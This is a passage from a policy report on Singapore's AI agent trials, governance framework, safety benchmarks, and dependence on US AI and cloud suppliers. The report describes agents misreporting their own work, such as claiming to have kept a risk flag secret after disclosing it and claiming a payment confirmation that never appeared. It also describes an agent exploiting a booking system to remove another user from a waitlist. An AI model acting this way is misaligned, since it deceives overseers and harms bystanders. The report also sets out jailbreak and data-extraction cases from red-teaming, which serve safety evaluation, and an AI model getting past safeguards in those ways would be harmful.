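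The agents' own reports were sometimes false. In a refund case, an agent recognised that it must not tell a customer about an internal risk flag, but then included the flag in its message and recorded that it had kept it secret. Anyone who reviews an agent's work should therefore check its messages and actions rather than rely on its summary.

The flight booking is the most relevant case for the sandbox because it was the only task that used a web browser. One agent clicked the "Pay" button but did not look at the page again. It wrote that it could see a payment confirmation message, although none had appeared. It then added two flights to the user's calendar and reported that the booking was complete. The agent could have avoided this by following the last step in the loop, which is to look again after each action.

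The study has limits. The other 11 tasks used direct connections to email, databases and similar tools, so they provide little evidence about how agents work from screenshots. The simulated users sometimes made up details or started to behave like assistants. The two institutes also got different results from the same tasks. On Singapore's six tasks, model B was fully correct and safe in 58% of runs when Singapore tested it, but in 35% when Korea did. Baek and colleagues take this as evidence that such tests are hard to reproduce. An agency should not decide whether to adopt an agent based on a single percentage from one laboratory.

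### Singapore's governance framework for AI agents

Companies in Singapore have official, voluntary guidance on these problems. IMDA developed the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which Teo launched at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents.

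Singapore already had a general AI framework from 2020 and a version for generative AI from 2024. Neither was written with AI that takes actions in mind, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*. An agent can act without permission, spread an error from one connected system to another, or behave unexpectedly when it interacts with other agents.

The new framework has four parts, which Conventus Law lists as organisational governance, technical safeguards, human oversight and "end-user enablement". For the social assistance agent, they might work like this:

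- **Organisational governance:** the agency names an official who is responsible for the agent's mistakes.
- **Technical safeguards:** the agent can open only approved websites.
- **Human oversight:** a person approves the declaration before the agent submits it.
- **End-user enablement:** social workers learn which errors to look for.

In May 2026, Sylvia Lim, a member of parliament, asked how the government would ensure human accountability when organisations have no explicit duty to disclose that an agent is dealing with the public. She also asked what would make the government replace the voluntary framework with enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. In its reply, MDDI (2026) described the framework as guidance for organisations.

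Her first question matters in practice because the driver in the example has less reason to suspect a made-up income figure if he does not know that an agent filled in his form. An agency could tell him in a sentence on the form, and the government could require this for public services without waiting for a wider law.

Singapore has no special law for AI agents, but MDDI has told parliament that existing regulations apply to them and that the government is reviewing how to strengthen its rules for more autonomous systems. In October, the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). At that point, nobody had reported a cyberattack by an unsupervised AI agent on a Singapore government agency.

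The government has also made the advice more practical. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) describes a starter kit for testing agents, which IMDA announced on 14 October. The kit covers the tools an agent uses, the information it accesses, the decisions it makes along the way and whether it stays within its permissions. Government agencies and more than 20 companies, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, contributed to it.

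One incident Chee reports shows why testers should look at an agent's steps as well as the outcome. A user in Australia asked an agent to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. Testers who checked only whether the agent had helped its user get into the class might have recorded a success.

### Safety benchmarks for several languages

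In the other project under this aim, Google DeepMind, IMDA and MLCommons are researching multilingual and multimodal benchmarks for AI models. Multimodal benchmarks cover media such as images and sound as well as text. MDDI says the work should support AI that respects "the nuance of local languages and cultures".

A chatbot that is safe in English may be unsafe in another language. Developers train most models on relatively little Khmer or Malay, and they often do most of their safety training in English. A model may process Khmer well enough to answer a harmful question but fail to refuse it.

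IMDA observed a striking example in a competition in which people tried to make AI applications reveal protected information. More than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries attempted seven challenges, in English and in regional languages. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) compares one participant's attempts on the same application in two languages:

| | English | Khmer |
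|---|---|---|
| Time until the application revealed the information | About 65 minutes | Immediate |
| Techniques the participant used | 58 | 1 |
| What worked | An argument about the application's own instructions | A simple question |

IMDA suggests the application had been trained on too little Khmer to recognise that several expressions all referred to the information it was supposed to protect. This is one person's experience with one application, so it does not show how large the gap usually is. The application could also protect its data on one attempt and reveal it on the next, so a fair comparison needs many attempts in each language.

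Translating an English test would solve only part of the problem. A translated question about American politics would not show whether a model repeats a Malaysian or Indonesian stereotype. Singaporeans also mix languages in one sentence, and an insult may depend on a word from a Chinese dialect. Native speakers need to write new questions and judge the replies.

Images add another difficulty. A photograph of a religious festival and a sentence about keeping a neighbourhood clean may each be harmless, but together they can insult a community. A benchmark that checks the text and the picture separately would miss the insult.

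In May, MDDI and Google did not name the benchmarks, list their languages or give a release date. Singapore has released more about its related projects. IMDA has published its first observations from the competition, which Google and AI Singapore supported as model developers, and promised a full report later in 2026. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"* describes how the institute and its foreign counterparts tested agents in several languages for data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity risks.

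### Google as a tester of its own technology

Google had a conflict of interest in both the trial and the white paper, because it supplied the agents and took part in the tests. It had an incentive to choose tasks its product could do and to describe failures gently. DeepMind's work on benchmarks creates a similar conflict, since its own models may later be tested on them.

The sandbox would have been much harder to run without Google, which knew the model and its filters and could work with the agencies. An independent laboratory would usually have to wait for a product's release and might not be able to change its default settings.

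The partners also published weaknesses in Google's technology, which suggests that Google wanted more than an advertisement. They reported that the agent sometimes followed misleading text and filled in forms with information it should have left out, and they warned that its screenshots could capture private data.

The reporting is less satisfactory. Readers cannot judge from words such as "occasionally" and "significant" how serious a failure is or whether a later version has improved. The partners' published accounts also do not compare Google's agent with another company's, so a ministry cannot tell which weaknesses are specific to Google's product. CSA's summary gives only one example of an open standard for agents, Google's own Agent2Agent protocol. The protocol may be a good choice, but readers would have more reason to trust the recommendation if the summary had compared it with an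 alternative.

The study by the two safety institutes avoided much of this conflict because no AI company helped write it. But the institutes kept the models anonymous, so a buyer cannot use the results to choose one. Singapore's agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic provide for further work on testing, though those companies also have products to sell.

Teo has argued that the country also needs independent testers. In *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*, she said that a company claiming its agent is safe is different from someone else attesting to it. In October, IMDA announced the first five companies accredited to test AI systems for others: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

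Chee also reports that Google was one of several companies to disclose this summer that their agents had hacked other organisations. This makes outside tests of Google's agents more urgent. GovTech could ask one of the accredited companies to repeat the social assistance trial with a current Google agent and a competitor's, and publish how often each follows misleading text or enters unnecessary data. IMDA and MLCommons could keep some of the benchmark questions secret from DeepMind so that its developers cannot prepare their models for them.

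## Reliance on a foreign supplier: data, access and choice of provider

Singapore's reliance on Google creates three risks. A foreign government could compel Google to disclose Singaporeans' data, or could cut off Singapore's access to a model. Switching to another supplier could also become too expensive. Singapore's government has strong technical protection against disclosure for some of its most sensitive systems. It plans to use several suppliers to keep its access to AI models. That would help if one company withdrew, but much less if the United States restricted them all, because Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are American.

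Each risk needs its own remedy. For example, storing data in Singapore does not ensure that a model stays available, and a ministry that runs Google's software on its own premises may find it harder to change supplier.

### Data that a foreign government could demand

In April 2026 Andre Low, a member of parliament, asked whether foreign companies' AI systems may process citizens' data. He also asked what would stop a foreign government from using its own laws to obtain that data. The argument for concern runs as follows:

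1. Singapore's agencies let foreign companies process citizens' data.
2. Those companies have to obey the laws of their home country, even when they work abroad.
3. The companies can read or retrieve the data.
4. A foreign government could therefore order a company to hand the data over.

MDDI (2026) replied on 7 April that the government uses technology from international vendors. The reply did not name any foreign laws or discuss their reach. The main American example of a law that reaches data abroad is the CLOUD Act of 2018, under which a valid legal order can require a US provider to produce data it controls, even if the data are stored outside the United States.

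MDDI disputed that vendors could hand the data over. It grants them access only to what they need, and expects them to encrypt the data, control who can open it and not keep it. Agencies may also require a vendor to keep sensitive data in Singapore, and contracts govern how the vendor may use it. MDDI said these measures "help to prevent" unauthorised disclosure, including disclosure demanded by foreign governments.

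Some of these safeguards would work much better than others against a legal order. Suppose a public officer asks a model on Google's cloud to summarise a family's application for financial help. Encryption protects the file in storage and on its way to Google, but the model normally needs readable text to write the summary. If Google deletes that text straight afterwards, it will have no copy to hand over when an order arrives a month later.

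Keeping the file in a Singapore data centre would help less, because the American law applies to the company wherever it stores the file. The contract is probably the weakest protection, because a company that must either break a customer's contract or defy a court at home may well break the contract.

MDDI says it monitors vendors and carries out regular security assessments, but it gave no results in its answer. It could also require suppliers to tell it about any foreign demand for Singapore's data, where the law allows.

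### Google's air-gapped cloud

For its most sensitive work, the government can use a version of Google's cloud that Google cannot reach. An air-gapped system has no connection to the internet or to any other outside network. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* explains how a customer sets one up:

1. Google checks that the customer's data centre has enough space, power and cooling, and a hardware company delivers racks of servers.
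2. Someone downloads Google's software on a computer with internet access and copies it to a portable drive.
3. Staff carry the drive into the data centre and load the software. They compare its checksum, a short code calculated from the files, to confirm that nothing has changed on the way.
4. The customer runs the system on site. Updates also have to come in on physical devices.

The Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies (CSIT), an agency in the defence ministry, began piloting an earlier version in November 2023. It had already given Google technical requirements for the product. CSIT (2023) announced it would install updates itself, including new AI models, and keep full operational control of the data and software.

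In August 2025 Google announced that CSIT, GovTech and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency, which serves the police and other home affairs agencies, would be able to run its Gemini models this way. GovInsider's *Singapore government first in Asia to deploy agentic AI* reports that officers could use the models to build AI agents without exposing sensitive data to the internet. The agencies do not appear to have said what they now run on the system.

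| Risk | What the air gap changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Compelled disclosure | Google has no connection through which to fetch data | People with access to the site could still copy data |
| Loss of access | Nobody can switch the model off from abroad | A foreign order could stop updates, new models and spare parts |
| Costly switching | Very little | The agency has equipment and applications set up for Google's platform |

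The air gap thus protects mainly against disclosure. It would mainly delay the effects of a loss of access, because an installed model would keep working but gradually fall behind newer ones. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks* describes a system engineered to stay disconnected "in perpetuity", but the public does not know whether Singapore's licences would let agencies keep using Gemini if a US order stopped Google from supporting it.

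Switching providers could even become harder. When Google announced the product in 2025, Gemini was the first proprietary frontier model that customers could run on their own premises, according to TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*. OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer their latest models for on-premises use. An agency that wanted to leave Google and keep its air gap would have needed an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. However, Google built the platform with open-source tools such as Kubernetes, which should make some applications easier to move.

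GovTech also uses Google's ordinary cloud for work that is confidential but not secret enough to need an air gap. Google guarantees that it will store and process the data for certain AI services entirely in Singapore. Goh Wei Boon, GovTech's chief executive, wanted this because "we care a lot about where the data goes" (Computer Weekly, *Google Cloud brings on-premise Gemini AI to Singapore*). But Google operates these machines, so GovTech has to rely more on deletion, encryption and contracts.

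GovTech offered selected officers Google Agentspace, a platform on which they can search across their work applications, use ready-made AI agents or build their own. One search could bring together emails, documents and case notes that used to be in separate systems. Goh said the agency would begin with a small number of licences and test the platform before expanding, which was a sensible way to limit both the data at risk and the cost of leaving. GovTech does not appear to have reported how many officers use Agentspace now.

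### The US order of June 2026

Export controls require a company to get its government's permission before supplying certain goods or technology to foreigners. Users can lose access to an AI model, as happened in June 2026. Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June: Claude Fable 5 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for selected cybersecurity partners. Both became unavailable three days later.

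- **12 June:** The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access, even foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that its other models stayed available.
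- **26 June:** The department exempted certain trusted partners from the order on Mythos 5, and a set of American organisations regained access.
- **30 June:** The department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its foreign partners.
- **1 July:** Anthropic restored Fable 5 for users worldwide.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same flaws. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised the US government early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security.

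Users in Singapore could not have avoided the cut-off by buying Fable 5 through another company, because Anthropic also had to restore the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Running it in a Singapore data centre would probably not have helped either, because the order covered transfers within a foreign country. Anthropic's plan to run its frontier models from Singapore may help keep data in the country, but it therefore offers little protection against a similar order.

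The legal basis for the order is disputed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Treating access to an AI model as an export was new, and one of Anthropic's customers sued. The law firm warns that the same reasoning could apply to any company that sells AI through the cloud, which would include Google.

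The order also needed approval from very few people. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed it and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026). A foreign customer may therefore get no warning of such an order.

### Does Singapore need frontier models?

Kenneth Tiong, an opposition member of parliament, had warned of this danger in May. The Online Citizen's *Kenneth Tiong warns ESR omits critical frontier AI access risk facing Singapore* (2026) reports that he drew on the work of Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment. Leicht expects three forces to limit access: security fears, a shortage of computing power, and the US government's use of access to pursue wider strategic aims.

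After the June order, Tiong asked how the government would secure continued access. The argument behind his question can be stated in five steps:

1. Singapore has important uses for frontier models.
2. It gets those models mainly from American companies.
3. The US government can stop foreigners from using them at short notice.
4. Singapore has no adequate replacement.
5. A decision in Washington could therefore interrupt important work in Singapore.

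In its answer of 7 July, MDDI agreed that export controls and geopolitics would continue to affect access, but disputed how much Singapore needs frontier models. It said these models help with advanced research and cybersecurity, but that such uses make up "a small proportion of AI demand" and capable models are already available for most others. For resilience, the government will keep access to a range of models through several providers.

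Much of this reply is convincing. A chatbot that explains childcare subsidies does not need the world's best model, and a teacher who loses Gemini for three weeks can plan lessons without it. But a use can be very important even if it makes up a small part of demand. If attackers had a much stronger hacking tool than the people defending Singapore's hospitals and power grid, they could do serious damage within a few weeks.

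MDDI gave no figures for its "small proportion", and did not answer Tiong's question about how far behind the frontier Singapore could accept being. Its position is reasonable if restricted models reach Singapore after a few weeks or months, but much harder to defend if the delay grows to several years, because even ordinary companies in Singapore would then compete with foreign rivals that had far better tools.

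### Four suppliers from one country

Using several providers protects Singapore from problems that affect one company at a time, such as a technical failure or a sudden price rise, but not from problems that affect them all. As a hypothetical example, if each of four American suppliers had a 5% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, for unrelated reasons, the chance of losing all four in the same year would be about one in 160,000. If there were also a 2% chance of a US order cutting off access to all American models, the risk of losing all four would be slightly above 2%, and adding a fifth American supplier would hardly reduce it.

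Using several providers would have protected customers from losing all access in June, because the order named two models from one company, and Google's and OpenAI's existing models remained available. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply chain risk in February. If so, Google's customers may be at less risk of losing access.

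However, OpenAI soon came under pressure too. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the US government's request, and it did not get approval for a broad launch until July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that companies now need the government's permission in practice, although the system is officially voluntary. The think tank opposes much of the administration's policy, but the sequence of events supports its point. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, also treats the June order as evidence of the control Washington could have over any AI laboratory.

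A total ban on American AI in Singapore seems unlikely. American companies would lose customers, and the US administration had earlier moved to scrap broad limits on AI exports. A delay before foreigners get the newest models is much more plausible. Using several American suppliers would offer little protection against such a delay, because the US government could ask each of them to hold back its models.

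The US framework for new models is unpublished, and, as Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions*, it is unclear whether it bars companies from sharing the models with foreign governments. The answer affects Singapore's chances of getting early access, which none of its suppliers has publicly promised.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

Singapore's most direct protection against a cut-off is to have its own copy of an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them, so an order to the developer could not disable copies already in Singapore.

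The Google partnership already includes both cloud-based models and models that run on users' own devices. If Google had to block foreign users, A*STAR's researchers could lose Co-Scientist, which runs on Google's cloud. Hospitals could keep using their copies of MedGemma, and the running assistant could still guide blind runners, because the models they use run locally.

Roy Ka-Wei Lee, an assistant professor at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, argues in *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?* (The Straits Times, 2026) that SEA-LION, the family of language models for Southeast Asia, would be a natural fallback for public services. He values regional models because they cover local languages and public-sector needs that global developers may neglect, and because Singapore can inspect and adapt them. He does not expect them to beat the best frontier models on every benchmark.

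MERaLiON, a family of models from A*STAR, could do the same for speech. A*STAR designed it to understand Singaporean accents and sentences that mix languages, which would be useful for a telephone helpline or for transcribing an interview with a social worker. It would not replace a frontier model for complex research or finding unknown software flaws, which are roughly the uses for which MDDI says frontier access is helpful.

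Neither the SEA-LION nor the MERaLiON family of models makes Singapore fully independent of foreign suppliers. The fourth version of SEA-LION builds on Google's Gemma 3, and MERaLiON's first version used OpenAI's open speech model, Whisper. If American companies stopped publishing their models, Singapore would keep those it has already downloaded, but its future models would be weaker. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks recent rulings have left the US government only a narrow legal path to regulating open-weight models. But Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects worries about open models to spread to paid online access and to models that run in other countries' data centres.

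Singapore could also build on Chinese models, since Chinese companies now publish the strongest open-weight ones. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was among the models that found the same software flaws as Fable 5. An agency that ran such a model on its own computers would not have to send data to China, but it would still need to test the model for political bias and hidden weaknesses, as it should with an American model.

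Computing power is another limit. GovInsider's *In a two-horse AI race* argues that small countries may develop AI models but will struggle to replicate the chips and data centres behind them. The most powerful chips come from a few American companies, and US export controls apply to those chips too. Chips already in Singapore would keep working, but there might not be enough if many agencies switched to local models at once.

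Lee suggests designing services so that one model can take over from another. A public service assistant could use a small local model for routine questions, a frontier model for complicated cases and human officers for sensitive decisions. If the frontier model became unavailable, the service might become slower or lose some features, but it would keep running.

SEA-LION's value as a fallback is plausible but unproven. GovTech could test it cheaply by switching a service from its main model to SEA-LION for a day and counting how many answers became wrong or slow. It does not appear to have published such a test.

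### The cost of leaving Google

Even without any government's involvement, agencies can become locked in to Google's cloud, just as companies can. The argument is that each new application makes it more expensive to leave, so Google could eventually raise prices or offer worse terms without losing the customer. Techgoondu (2025) describes how Google bundles AI tools with its cloud to win customers in Southeast Asia. The bundle can be good value, but a customer who comes for Gemini may also move its databases and security tools to Google.

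The government disputes that it will depend on one company. Teo told a summit in Jakarta on 17 June, five days after the US order, that a healthy digital economy needs a mix of suppliers and that businesses should be able to switch vendors quickly when something goes wrong. According to AsiaOne's *Choose value over origin* (2026), she described AI sovereignty as the autonomy to make smart choices. In her view, performance, price, security and resilience should matter more than whether a product comes from "country A or country B".

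Singapore buys from several companies, but that does not protect an individual agency from depending on one supplier. If one ministry builds everything on Google and another builds everything on Microsoft, each would still pay a lot to switch. Being able to use other companies' models on Google's cloud reduces dependence on Gemini, but not on the cloud itself.

In November 2025, Yip Hon Weng, a member of parliament, asked what share of Singapore's critical digital infrastructure relies on a few global cloud companies, how serious a national security risk this was, and what a planned Digital Infrastructure Act would require. Legal Wires' *Reliance on a Few Major Cloud Providers and Assessment of Security Risk* reproduces the question. The share alone would not be enough to judge the risk, because a system that can move to another cloud overnight is much safer than one that needs a year, even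 if both use Google today.

By July 2026, MDDI and IMDA were consulting on a bill intended to make major cloud and data centre services more secure and resilient. ACT (2026), a technology trade association, supported this aim and welcomed the bill's initial exclusion of "software as a service", meaning finished applications that people use over the internet. Google Workspace for Education is such an application, so the bill would presumably not cover schools' use of it at first.

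Better security can prevent an outage, but it does not make changing suppliers cheaper. Agencies could lower that cost by asking for three things before they sign a contract: an estimate of the cost of moving, the right to export their data and the instructions for their AI agents in a usable format, and a trial move of one small application. The trial would be especially useful because it would reveal costs that neither side had thought of.

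### A state-owned alternative

Gerald Giam, another member of parliament, proposed a more ambitious answer, a government-owned AI corporation. He asked whether the government would fund exploratory projects through one, and whether it would do better than foreign companies where control of data and the public interest matter most.

In its reply on 12 February 2026, MDDI (2026) did not answer yes or no. It said it weighs performance, security, resilience and cost when it develops AI capabilities. It uses local expertise and works with foreign companies that can pass on knowledge, build skills and create jobs. This suggests the government prefers partnerships, though it did not rule out a corporation.

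A state company could run open-weight models for several ministries and keep engineers who know how to replace one model with another. That would reduce the risks of disclosure and lock-in. It would do less to secure access to the most advanced models, because Singapore would still lack the computing power to train one, and the company would still need foreign chips. Ministries could also become locked in to the state company if it faced no competition.

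Independent writers disagree about how much national control over cloud computing and AI is worthwhile. Whyman (2025), in *Sovereign Cloud–AI Conundrum*, argues that such controls raise costs, slow growth and reduce innovation, which makes an economy less competitive. This is a serious objection for a small country that wants to get ahead by using AI quickly, and it applies most strongly to rules that would force every agency and company to use local systems.

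Lee wants Singapore to keep working with foreign companies, but on better terms. He argues that it should own the workflows, safeguards and tests around a model even when it does not own the model. He also warns in The Straits Times that the country should not become merely a test bed for foreign companies. *Singapore's AI strategy risks becoming a consumption plan, not a capability plan* (The Online Citizen, 2026) makes a similar complaint in its title, but accepts that Singapore has an advantage as a place where banks, hospitals and regulators solve problems together.

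Whyman and Lee disagree less than they seem to. Whyman objects to the cost of broad controls, while Lee's proposals could apply to a fairly small number of critical services. GovTech already makes a similar distinction when it reserves the air-gapped cloud for highly sensitive systems and uses ordinary cloud services elsewhere. It could treat access the same way and pay for a tested fallback only where an interruption would do serious harm.

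### Between the United States and China

Singapore's choice of suppliers is also a diplomatic matter. Liow (2026) writes in *Threading the Needle* that the country's leaders see growing protectionism and power politics replacing the open order in which it prospered. Choosing the best product regardless of origin becomes harder if either Washington or Beijing treats the purchase as a sign of loyalty.

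The United States leads Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the AI supply chain from minerals to chips, and Singapore took part in its first summit in December 2025. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. MDDI (2026) told parliament on 9 September that Singapore had received an invitation to this body and would consider it alongside its other work with China. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations has no common position on either grouping.

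The ministry called one-to-one comparisons between such initiatives "less meaningful" than Singapore's overall relationship with each partner. It pointed to a cyber dialogue with the United States, a digital policy dialogue with China, and a UN-linked commission on AI with members from both countries. This caution keeps Singapore's options open, as it could lose access to one side's technology by committing early to the other. But good relations did not exempt Singapore from the US order in June, which applied to foreigners of every nationality.
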